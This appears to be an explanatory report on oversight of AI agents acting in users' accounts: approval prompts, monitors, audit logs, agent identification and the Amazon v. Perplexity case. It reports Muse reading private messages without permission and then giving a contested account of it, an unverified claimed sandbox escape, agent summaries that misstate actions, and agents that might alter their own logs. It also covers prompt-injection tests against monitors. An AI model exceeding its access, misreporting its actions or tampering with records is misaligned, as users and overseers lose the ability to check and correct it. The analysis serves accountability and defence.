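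Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for approval. Partway through a session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

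The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic used this study to justify its own product decision, and the conditions favoured the software. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and the commands were the kind the check is meant to block. A monitor for dangerous actions wouldn't be expected to stop an email offering the plumber the wrong day, because that email is harmful only in light of the user's plans.

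The results may also not carry over to email for other reasons. Most people can judge a message to their landlord more easily than a programmer can judge an unfamiliar command. In Anthropic's own data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention when a decision is larger and easier to understand, though they may also reject a plan just because they want a different one. On the other hand, the testers were at their screens in the middle of the task. Someone using Muse might answer a prompt on a phone hours after making the request, without having seen the emails that led to it. The study is good evidence that attention falls as prompts accumulate, but it doesn't show what share of bad emails users would refuse to send.

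Studies of consumer software also give mixed results. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), an article from a marketing agency, cites a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appeared on harmless sites. But people continued past fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, so a warning can work if it is rare and usually right. An earlier study by Felt and others surveyed 308 people and observed 25 in a laboratory, and found that only 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an Android app.

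Monitors can also fail. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including tasks in a web browser. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automatic reviewer. The tests used software from July 2026 and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, so they do not show how safe the current consumer products are.

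An example with invented numbers shows how small error rates add up. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, 1 in 500 is wrong, and the user sees a prompt for every action and refuses half of the wrong ones.

- 40 actions a day make 14,600 a year.
- At 1 in 500, about 29 of those are wrong.
- The user refuses half, which leaves about 15 wrong actions a year.

If the user refused only 13.6% of the wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did, about 25 would go ahead. A monitor that blocked 89% would let about three through, but only if it detected ordinary mistakes as well as it detects dangerous commands. In all three cases, the agent is right 99.8% of the time, so the user sees hundreds of correct actions for each wrong one and has good reason to stop reading closely.

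### Do prompts keep the user in charge or shift the blame?

The case for confirmation prompts is that users know what they wanted and will bear the consequences. A user who refuses an action also prevents the harm, whereas an audit can only find it afterwards. OpenAI told users of its 2025 agent, "you're always in control", partly because the agent asked for confirmation before consequential actions. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* objected that OpenAI ultimately left the trade-offs to users, who had to decide what information to give the agent.

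Critics of approval prompts argue that they can make users responsible for things they could not check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A user who approves an agent's order for a water filter sees the item and the price, but the prompt is unlikely to show whether the agent misread an old receipt or whether text planted on a web page led it to a particular seller. If the filter doesn't fit, the record shows that the user approved the order. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, raises a related concern that prompts users ignore or passively click through create an illusion of oversight.

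The critics are right about prompts for technical steps and prompts that come dozens of times a day. Their argument is weaker when a prompt shows a message's recipient and full text, because the user can check both in a few seconds. The prompt should take the details of the action from the request the platform will receive, because a summary written by the agent can repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

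A common response to approval fatigue is to reserve a small number of prompts for actions that the user cannot undo. The Frontier Model Forum calls for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommends the same for Muse Wonder, its family of models for agents. Digital Applied also argues that when an agent asks for approval should depend on whether the action can be reversed. Microsoft says of business agents that the safest platform is not the one with the most approval gates, and that the controls should be out of the agent's reach.

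Current products don't follow this principle closely. Gmail lets a user cancel an email for at most 30 seconds after sending it, while shops usually accept returns for weeks, so by this principle sending an email needs a confirmation prompt more than buying a water filter does. Claude in Chrome does the reverse. It forbids purchases but, in its default mode, can send an email without asking. A social media post is in between, because the user can delete it but people may already have seen it.

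Fewer prompts also mean that more mistakes go ahead. In the illustration above, suppose that only 4 of the 40 daily actions cannot be undone and the agent asks only about those. The user then sees 1,460 prompts a year instead of 14,600, and about three of them concern a wrong action. With fewer prompts, the user is more likely to catch those three. The other 26 or so wrong actions go ahead without a prompt, and the user can reverse them only by noticing before the shop's return period ends or Gmail empties the trash after 30 days.

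## What record does the user get, and what does it leave out?

A user who wants to catch an agent's mistakes in time to reverse them can start with the provider's action log. Meta promises Muse users a list of actions. OpenAI's 2025 agent gives the user a conversation with a browsing history and screenshots attached.

### Muse's audit trail and the files behind it

According to Meta (2026), the audit trail covers "everything" that Muse has done, along with what it plans to do next. A user who sees that Muse plans to cancel a subscription can stop it beforehand. But Meta's announcement doesn't specify what an entry contains. An entry might be only "Emailed landlord", or it might include the address, the full text and the time. The announcement also doesn't specify whether "everything" includes the emails Muse reads, how long the trail is kept, whether the user can download it, or whether it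 remains after the user deletes the conversation.

Muse keeps more detailed records too. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that users can open session logs in Muse's file browser, along with the instructions Meta gives the agent. Meta's David Singleton said on X that the company wants people to be able to see the files Muse writes as it works. TIME says it is unclear whether most users know about these files. Users can also ask Muse to export a copy of them.

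*I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes an export of the files Muse could access. Muse sent them to James's Google Drive in an archive that unpacked to 6.8 GB. Besides system software and product manuals, the archive contained agent logs, memory files and records of 113 subagents, the helpers that Muse starts to handle parts of a task. The subagents' records included traces, which list a program's steps in order.

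An auditor would want those traces, because a log of the main conversation could omit what the subagents did. But few users could find one wrong email in 6.8 GB of files. The archive also held SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers. James did not establish whether the keys worked, but warned Meta that sensitive material could leave the agent's environment through an ordinary chat. Anyone who exports Muse's logs for a friend or a lawyer to examine should therefore check what else is in the archive.

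The memory files are easier to read than the traces, but they record Muse's conclusions about people, not its actions. According to TIME, Muse updates its notes on the user every hour, along with notes on people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including their shared interests and disputes. A note that two friends have fallen out suggests that Muse read about it, but doesn't show which message it read or when. The user can tell Muse to forget a fact, but the message in which the user shared it may stay in the chat. TIME found that Muse is instructed not to point this out.

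### What ChatGPT keeps

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, takes screenshots of its browser to read the page and decide where to click. The screenshots stay in the conversation history, along with the chat and the agent's browsing history, until the user deletes them. If two water filters arrive instead of one, a screenshot of the checkout page may show the quantity displayed before the agent placed the order.

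The agent takes these screenshots to do its work, so there may not be one for every click. A price could change after the last screenshot but before the shop accepts the order. The agent also doesn't capture passwords or other sensitive data that the user types while controlling the browser. This protects privacy, but if the user takes over at the checkout and then hands control back, the screenshots may not show who changed the delivery address.

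A connector has no page to screenshot, so the user's only record is what remains in the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page on deleting and archiving chats, deleting a conversation also deletes any data from connected apps that ChatGPT kept in it. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from getting new data but does not change past conversations. After a suspicious email, the user should therefore disconnect the mailbox first, then save a copy of the conversation, and delete the conversation last, if at all. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file the user has saved separately remains after the chat is deleted.

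According to DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, OpenAI keeps text, screenshots and session data from the cloud browser for 90 days after the user deletes them, compared with 30 days for ordinary chats. Magic Mirror Security, which sells security software, also gives 90 days for the ChatGPT agent. During that time OpenAI may still hold the evidence, but the user can no longer open it in the app.

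Some activity never enters the user's history. Incognito mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser signs the user out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI stores any chats separately from the account for 30 days to detect abuse. This may suit someone who shares a computer, but it leaves no record of the session in the account to review later.

OpenAI has since moved on to other agents. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) lists ChatGPT Work, Codex and dots, and it is unclear whether the rules for the 2025 agent apply unchanged to all of them. This matters most for dots, since *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes new agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities". If a dot kept months of errands in one conversation, deleting that conversation could remove months of evidence.

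The table compares the two records. In the Muse column, "not stated" means that Meta's launch announcement does not answer the question.

| Question | Muse's audit trail | ChatGPT agent's history |
|---|---|---|
| Does it list every outside action? | Meta promises "everything" | Unclear; it has a chat, browsing history and screenshots |
| Does it show action details? | Not stated | Where a screenshot or the chat contains them |
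| Does it show what the agent read? | Not stated | Pages in screenshots, and app data kept in the chat |
| How long does the user have it? | Not stated | Until the user deletes it |
| Can the user export it? | Not stated for the trail; Muse can export its files | Chats, yes; screenshots, unclear |
| Does deleting the chat delete it? | Not stated | Yes, including the screenshots |
| Does the agent write it? | Not stated | The agent writes its side of the chat; the screenshots are direct captures |

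ChatGPT has clearer rules for deleting history, and its screenshots let the user check a purchase without relying on the agent's description. Muse's list of actions could be more useful day to day, since it is quicker to read than a long conversation.

### Histories at other companies, and an agent at home

Other companies' chat histories give some idea of what records a user might find, but their rules for chats do not establish what their current agents record. In 2025 Google kept activity in Gemini, its AI assistant, for 18 months by default, and users could choose a different period. Microsoft also kept conversations with its Copilot assistant for 18 months. Anthropic kept Claude's conversations until the user deleted them, and normally removed them from its systems within 30 days after that. Perplexity saved users' questions to its assistant as threads in a library. Amazon's Buy for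 Me, which ordered goods from other companies' websites, listed the purchases with the user's Amazon orders, but the list did not show which pages the software had visited to make them.

Clearing a history doesn't undo what the agent did. In Copilot, clearing the history appears to remove scheduled tasks along with the conversations, but web apps those tasks already put online keep running. A user who clears the history before checking such an app may lose the easiest way to find out how it was made.

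OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, leaves the log with the user. It has saved its sessions, including tool calls and their results, as ordinary files. The user can keep these files for years and copy them without asking a company, but can also edit them, as can the agent if it has permission to change files in that folder. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) points out that no provider controls the log on personal hardware, so no one else can vouch that it exists, is complete and has not changed.

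A separate program can keep a second record. One such program, OpenShell from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs an agent in a closed-off environment and logs every attempt to connect to anything outside it. Each entry gives the destination, the program that made the attempt, and whether OpenShell allowed it. A user could learn from this log that the agent contacted Gmail at 2:03 a.m., but not which email it sent.

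### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

To send an email through a connector, a language model produces a request containing the recipient's address and the text. Ordinary software passes the request to the email platform and receives a reply, such as a message ID or an error. If the software logs the full request and reply at that moment, an auditor can see what the agent tried to send and whether the platform accepted it.

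The model writes its summary afterwards from the text still in its context, which in a long task may include only a shortened version of the early steps. It can report that it answered the landlord when the request failed, or describe the email it planned to send instead of the one it sent. A chat transcript preserves these mistakes, so it is good evidence of what the agent told the user but only indirect evidence of what the agent did.

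The archive in Google Drive proves that James's export took place, but the only evidence of an escape from the closed-off environment where Muse runs is Muse's claim in the chat. James did not demonstrate an escape and calls the claim unverified. Muse also put the archive at 2.86 GB in the chat, while James's notes recorded about 2.7 GB, and James has not reconciled the two figures.

The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to explain what it did. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Verge about Jason Aten, a contributing editor at Inc. Magazine. Muse asked Aten about a conversation in Apple's Messages that he says it had no permission to read. Muse replied that it had seen only "the notification previews". TechRadar's headline, *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, contradicts that account. A log of which notifications and files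 the Mac app had opened could help show which is right, while further questions to Muse would only produce more of its own explanations.

Records from the controlling software have another advantage, because they can include actions that the agent attempted but didn't complete. Docker, which sells software that runs programs in closed-off environments, explains that the software can allow an agent's action, deny it or hold it for a person to decide. Docker argues that the allowed actions can be reconstructed from what the agent produced, but the denied and held ones are visible only where the software enforces the rules. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is sound, because an email that the software blocks never reaches the sent folder.

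Meta promises a trail of what Muse "has done and plans to do", but this might not include attempts blocked by Sentinel, the second agent that checks Muse's actions. If Muse tried five times in one night to send a bank statement to a stranger and Sentinel blocked every attempt, the user would want to know even though no harm occurred, because Muse could be following a planted instruction.

Where the log is stored also affects whether the agent can alter it. James's archive appears to contain the environment in which Muse runs. An agent with full administrator rights there could alter the log files stored in it. It is unclear whether the audit trail in the app comes from those files or from services outside the agent's reach, such as Sentinel. If it comes from the files, an agent under attack might be able to change that trail. Zhang's proposed system avoids this by treating the agent as untrusted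 and having a separate program write the log. It still does not protect the log from someone with full control of the computer.

Software records have weaknesses too. A connector's log misses anything the agent does in the browser. An operating system can log much more, but Zhang notes that it records low-level technical operations without linking them to what the agent was trying to do. Even a perfect record of an email offering the plumber Tuesday can't show whether the user asked for Tuesday. The auditor needs the conversation to check that, so a good log keeps the user's request next to the software's record of the result.

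### What business customers get

Businesses can often get the agent's records without going through the employee who uses it. OpenAI logs ChatGPT's calls to connected apps, and since 2024 it has also offered its largest customers a compliance interface that lets other software collect conversation records. Microsoft's Purview service lets an organisation's administrators search records of how employees use the business version of Copilot. If an employer has already collected a conversation, it still has that copy after the employee deletes the original.

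Administrators can also set how long the records last. OpenAI says files saved in ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces follow the workspace's retention policy. Ordinary subscribers decide chat by chat what to keep, and may delete the record of an agent's actions when they clear out old chats.

Docker's *Audit logs* describes the fuller set of tools that a security team can expect. Docker can show the records on a web page, export them as a spreadsheet file, or supply them through a programming interface. It can also stream them to a SIEM, which gathers logs from across an organisation and alerts staff to suspicious patterns. Docker's software generates these records only for licensed developers whose organisation enforces a policy, so there are none for someone who uses it outside such an organisation.

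Docker's records, however, show who made a request, what it was aimed at and what the policy decided, but never the prompt, the agent's output or the values in the request. If an agent ordered two filters instead of one, such a log could show that it had permission to contact the shop, but not how many filters it ordered. The consumer version of ChatGPT agent may have a screenshot showing the quantity, so business logs are not always more detailed. Their main advantage is that a second person can review them, and software can raise an alarm, without waiting for the user to notice a problem.

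Small businesses get less of this separation. Meta launched a version of Muse for them on 29 September (Meta, *The Future Is for Everyone*, 2026). According to Foroudian's *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (2026), it adds business skills and connectors for services such as Shopify and QuickBooks, and the owner still approves what Muse publishes, sends or spends. In a one-person business, the same person still gives the agent its tasks, approves its actions and looks for mistakes.

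### VentureBeat's test of Muse

A week before that launch, the technology site VentureBeat examined what happens when an employee brings the consumer version of Muse to work. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports two tests. In the first, VentureBeat gave Muse seven requests in plain English and no code. Muse built a working app for tracking business deals. The app could import data, calculate the total value of four deals ($140,000), and reject text entered in a number field.

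The second test is more relevant to auditing because Muse edited data in an outside account. VentureBeat connected Muse to a live Google Sheet on a personal account and asked it to add a row about a deal. Muse did so in nine seconds, filling in the time, headline, source and web address.

VentureBeat then checked whether an employer could see such activity. It found no administrator console for Muse, no export of audit records to security systems and no link to software that prevents data leaks, either in Meta's launch documents or in the product. Meta did not respond before publication. The employer would have had no central view of the audit trail that Muse gave the employee.

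Columbus acknowledges the limits of these tests. VentureBeat used a personal Google account with no corporate systems attached, so it did not find out whether a company's existing security tools would have detected or blocked Muse. The tests did not show data leaking or controls being evaded, or measure how many employees use Muse this way. The article also does not mention any check of whether Muse's audit trail was complete. VentureBeat could have compared the trail with the spreadsheet's version history to see whether the new row appeared in both with the same contents.

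When a user connects an app through OAuth, the platform keeps a record of the permission. Giving Muse an API key instead creates no such permission, and the article warns that a security tool that watches only OAuth permissions will miss the connection. An individual who checks only an account's list of connected apps can miss it for the same reason, and has to look for the key on the service's own page for API keys.

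### Reviewing a week in ten minutes

An ordinary user cannot read everything an agent did in a week. At the invented rate of 40 actions a day used earlier, ten minutes would allow about two seconds for each of 280 actions. If the user looks only at the four actions a day that cannot be undone, there are 28 to check and about 21 seconds for each. It therefore makes sense to start with whatever the agent sent, posted or bought, in roughly this order:

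1. **Two minutes on the agent's log.** Open the audit trail or the recent conversations, including scheduled tasks. Note what the agent says it sent, bought, posted or deleted.
2. **Three minutes on email.** In Gmail, search for `in:sent newer_than:7d` and open any message you don't remember writing. Check the full recipient address. Then look in the trash, and in the settings for unfamiliar filters or forwarding addresses.
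3. **Two minutes on shopping.** Check recent orders, cancellations, returns and subscriptions, and compare the amounts with the card statement.
4. **Two minutes on social accounts.** Look at recent posts, comments and sent messages in the accounts the agent can use.
5. **One minute on access.** Look at each account's connected apps and signed-in devices, and remove anything the agent no longer needs.

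The user should check the agent's log against the account, and also look in the account for actions missing from the log. If the sent folder contains an email that the user doesn't recognize and the log doesn't include, the user should disconnect the agent and save the evidence before investigating further. Asking the agent "What did you do this week?" is a quick way to start a list of its actions, but the answer shouldn't replace these checks.

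This review would catch a duplicate order or an email to a stranger. It would be much less likely to catch one wrong fact in an email to the right person, especially if the agent writes in the user's usual style. It would also miss most of what the agent read. An agent can go through years of medical letters without changing the sent folder or the order history, and the user would need a log of the agent's searches to find out. If the agent sent a message and then permanently deleted it, the user's mailbox may no longer contain a copy, though the recipient's does.

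Tasks the agent failed to do are also hard to find, because neither record has an entry for them. If the user asked for a reply to the landlord by Wednesday and the agent never wrote one, the log and the sent folder would still match, and the user would have to remember the request to notice the omission.

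## Can the account platform tell the agent from the user, and can it refuse the agent?

A sent folder or order history normally shows that someone sent an email or placed an order. Whether the platform's records also show that an agent did it depends mostly on how the agent accessed the account.

### What each route leaves in the account

| How the agent works | What the platform can record | What the user can see | Where to end the access |
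|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | The program's name and its requests | An entry in the list of connected apps | The list of connected apps |
| Browser in the provider's cloud | A separate signed-in session | An extra device in the login list | The login list |
| The user's own browser | The user's usual session | Usually nothing | The agent's own settings |
| API key | Which key the program used | The key's name, and sometimes its last use | The service's page for keys |
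| App on the user's computer | The user's usual device | Usually nothing | The computer's permission settings |

Connectors leave the clearest trace. A Google account has a page that lists the outside apps connected to it, roughly what each can access, and when the user agreed. The user can delete a connection there. The page doesn't show what the apps have done, so a user can see that an agent is allowed to send mail but not whether it has sent any.

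The sent folder contains the recipient, text and time of each message, but an email the agent sent looks just like one the user typed. The technical headers, which Gmail displays under "Show original", sometimes contain a clue. Mail sent through Gmail's programming interface has usually had a header line containing gmailapi.google.com and a number for the program's project at Google. The line doesn't include the agent's name, and emails the agent writes on Gmail's website don't have it. On a computer, Gmail also has a "Details" link below the inbox that lists recent access by type, network address and time. A user who checks soon enough may be able to match a strange email to an outside app.

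Order histories are less helpful. Amazon's shows the item, price, delivery address and payment method, but not which browser or program placed the order. Large shops generally also keep network addresses and device details to detect fraud, but customers don't see them on the order page.

Facebook and Instagram list where an account is logged in, with the type of device, an approximate location and a date. An agent in a cloud browser may appear as an unfamiliar computer in a city the user has never visited, because the location shown is the data centre's. The list doesn't show which device posted a particular comment. Twitter used to name the app under each post, as in "Twitter for iPhone", but dropped the label in December 2022.

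API keys are the easiest route to overlook, because they don't appear in the list of connected apps. Gmail has something similar called an app password, a 16-character code that gives an older mail program access to the whole mailbox. Google lists app passwords on a separate page, so a user who gives one to an agent and later checks only the connected apps won't see it, even though the agent can still read and send mail. If two agents share a key, the service can't tell their requests apart, so it helps to create a separate key for each agent and name it after the agent.

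Suppose an order that the user doesn't remember was placed at 2:10 a.m. If the agent uses a cloud browser, the shop may have a record of a session from a data centre at that time. This suggests that the agent placed the order, though a thief could rent a computer in the same data centre. If the agent works in the browser on the user's laptop, the shop's evidence fits the agent, the user and anyone else in the house equally well. The agent's own log may then be the only record that can show who placed the order.

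### How an agent can identify itself

The simplest way for a platform to recognize an agent is by the user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version to every site it visits. An agent could add its own name there, but its provider can leave the name out or use a different one, and an unrelated program can copy a trusted agent's name.

Websites can also use a public file called robots.txt to list programs they don't want visiting. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon used this file to turn away ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live web pages for ChatGPT. The file is not legally binding, and a program can ignore it.

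A signed web request is much harder to fake. The agent provider creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. For each request, the provider's software uses the private key to sign details such as the time and the name of the site it is contacting. That site uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature, and an expiry time limits how long a copied one works.

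The signature identifies the provider but doesn't show what the user asked for. But if a shop stored the signature with each order, an auditor could show that the agent placed an order missing from the provider's log.

The delegation tokens described earlier would identify the user as well as the agent, but the platform has to accept them, and most of the proposals are still drafts.

Adoption of request signing is uneven. The underlying method has been an internet standard since February 2024, and in 2025 an IETF working group began adapting it for bots and agents. OpenAI's 2025 agent could sign its requests. Amazon's cloud business has added signature checks to the filter it sells to websites, as have other companies that protect sites from bots. But Perplexity declined to label Comet's agent for Amazon, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon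 complained that Muse doesn't disclose that it is an agent either. It is unclear how much agent traffic carries a signature today.

### What platforms' terms require

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, and limit them to the public parts of its website, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). EMARKETER's *Amazon implements guardrails as AI agents threaten traffic, ad revenues* adds that agents may not imitate people or evade captchas, the puzzles sites use to block bots. Amazon can also restrict any agent at its "sole discretion". An agent that identifies itself therefore still has no right to enter a customer's account.

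In February 2026 eBay also updated its terms to ban agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Under its automation rules, X forbids using scripts to control its website and can permanently suspend accounts that do so. A suspended user would lose the account even if they didn't know the agent used scripts.

### Amazon sues over an agent that looked like Chrome

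The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet existed. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint dates it to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called Buy with Pro placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the shop. Amazon says it detected Comet in its shop in August 2025, and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection.

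According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025, after technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop also failed. The complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, accuses Perplexity of falsely identifying the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome. PPC Land reports that the accusation is based on Comet allegedly sending the same user-agent string as Chrome.

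That similarity alone is weak evidence of deception. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and other Chromium-based browsers also send strings that look like Chrome's. The more important allegation is that Comet sent nothing to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

Perplexity answered in a blog post called "Bullying is Not Innovation", arguing that login details stay on the user's device and that the agent "works for the user, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon", according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown*.

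Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity accessed its computers and that the customers' consent did not authorise that access.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). She drew on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which an appeals court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook. In her view, customers' permission for the agent to enter their accounts was not enough without Amazon's. She considered it a close question.

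The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Judge Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask a higher court to pause it, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then paused the order. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause on 17 March, the day the order would have taken effect.

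Several civil liberties groups filed briefs supporting Perplexity's appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed jointly with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another brief, asking the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. The judges did not seem friendly to Perplexity at the June hearing, though Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) noted that they struggled with both sides' arguments.

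### The Ninth Circuit rules that the user accesses Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction and returned the case to the district court. SCC Online (2026) names the panel as Judges Milan D. Smith Jr., Eric C. Tung and John Charles Hinderaker. Their decision depended on the route that information takes when a Comet user asks the agent to find a product, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out:

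1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The agent carries out the instruction in Comet, and Comet sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's in this sequence. The court read "access" as entering a computer system and concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's.

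The court also rejected the argument that Perplexity accessed Amazon by using the agent as its tool, because the customer was the one using it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which the judges took to mean a person or an organisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their view that the agent, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

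The court drew on two earlier cases involving Facebook. In one, Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. In the other, BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and a district court had not treated this as access. Comet's agent does more than BrandTotal's extension because it also clicks. But with both products, the company's own servers do not contact the website, which the court considered decisive.

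The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. California's law defines access more broadly, but the court held that liability under it also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access.

Amazon also failed to show enough harm to justify an injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court considered the claim that the agent might not choose the best price or product to be weak and abstract, and was not convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns.

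The decision makes sense as a limit on an anti-hacking law, but it is an odd description of who does the shopping. A customer might ask for "a good water filter" and go to bed, leaving Perplexity's servers to choose the page, the seller and which button to click. The law would still treat the customer as the one accessing Amazon. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, raises a related objection in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), arguing that the panel overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the agent. An auditor shouldn't treat the ruling as evidence that the customer personally chose anything.

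### What the ruling leaves undecided

The court ruled only on access under the two anti-hacking laws, based on the facts in front of it. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service.

The law firm Ropes & Gray describes an earlier case in which hiQ Labs, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won a Ninth Circuit ruling under the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake ones, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

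An agent that runs in its provider's cloud may also get a different result. Muse has its own virtual machine and browser, as PPC Land reports, so its requests go from Meta's computers to the shop without passing through the user's. ChatGPT's cloud browser works much the same way. Cooley's lawyers think such direct communication, or greater control by the provider, could still count as access by the company.

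Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. This design is safer for the provider in court but may leave the user with less evidence for an audit. A cloud browser appears in the login list as a separate device, while the platform has almost nothing to distinguish an agent in the user's own browser from the user.

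Users may face legal risk too. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers, since the court treats them as the people who access Amazon's site. A company would have commercial reasons not to sue its own shoppers. It could more easily close their accounts, but the ruling doesn't settle when it may do that.

### Amazon tries again, and blocks Muse

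On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, which MLex (2026) summarises, Amazon argued that website owners are entitled to guard against an agent's "rogue actions and unintended consequences" and are best placed to do so. The court rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

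Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. If the accusation concerns how Comet's requests reach Amazon, it could undermine the main fact behind the August decision. That decision concerned only the injunction, so it did not settle the lawsuit.

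Amazon started blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, less than two weeks after its launch. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had agreed to. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

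Amazon complained in particular that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Hiding passwords from the model, as Meta promises to do, protects them if the agent is tricked, but Amazon's customers have still given their passwords to another company.

The block shows that a site can keep out an agent even if the agent doesn't identify itself. Cloud agents are often easy to recognise because their requests come from data centres, while ordinary shoppers mostly use home or mobile connections. An agent in the user's own browser is harder to spot. A site may have to look for unusual click patterns, and could block a person who shops quickly or uses software to help with a disability.

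### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Platforms have a good argument that they need to know when an agent is present. Suppose a fault makes one provider's agent place every order twice. A shop that can recognise the agent can pause it, find the affected orders and contact those customers. Otherwise, the duplicate orders look like thousands of customers' own purchases.

Identification also helps with stolen accounts. A login from an unfamiliar data centre is a common sign of theft, and an unlabelled cloud agent produces the same sign. A shop that ignores it makes life easier for thieves, while one that acts on it locks out customers who authorised an agent. When a customer later says "I didn't order this", the shop needs to know whether to look for an intruder or an agent's mistake. (Who then bears the cost is a separate question.)

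Agent providers reply that customers should be able to choose who helps them use their accounts. A shop doesn't get to approve a customer's password manager, and it would be strange if it could turn away a customer who asks a relative to place an order. Providers also have good reason to think that labeling their agents would get them blocked. Amazon's terms bar even agents that identify themselves from customer accounts, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google, OpenAI and Meta.

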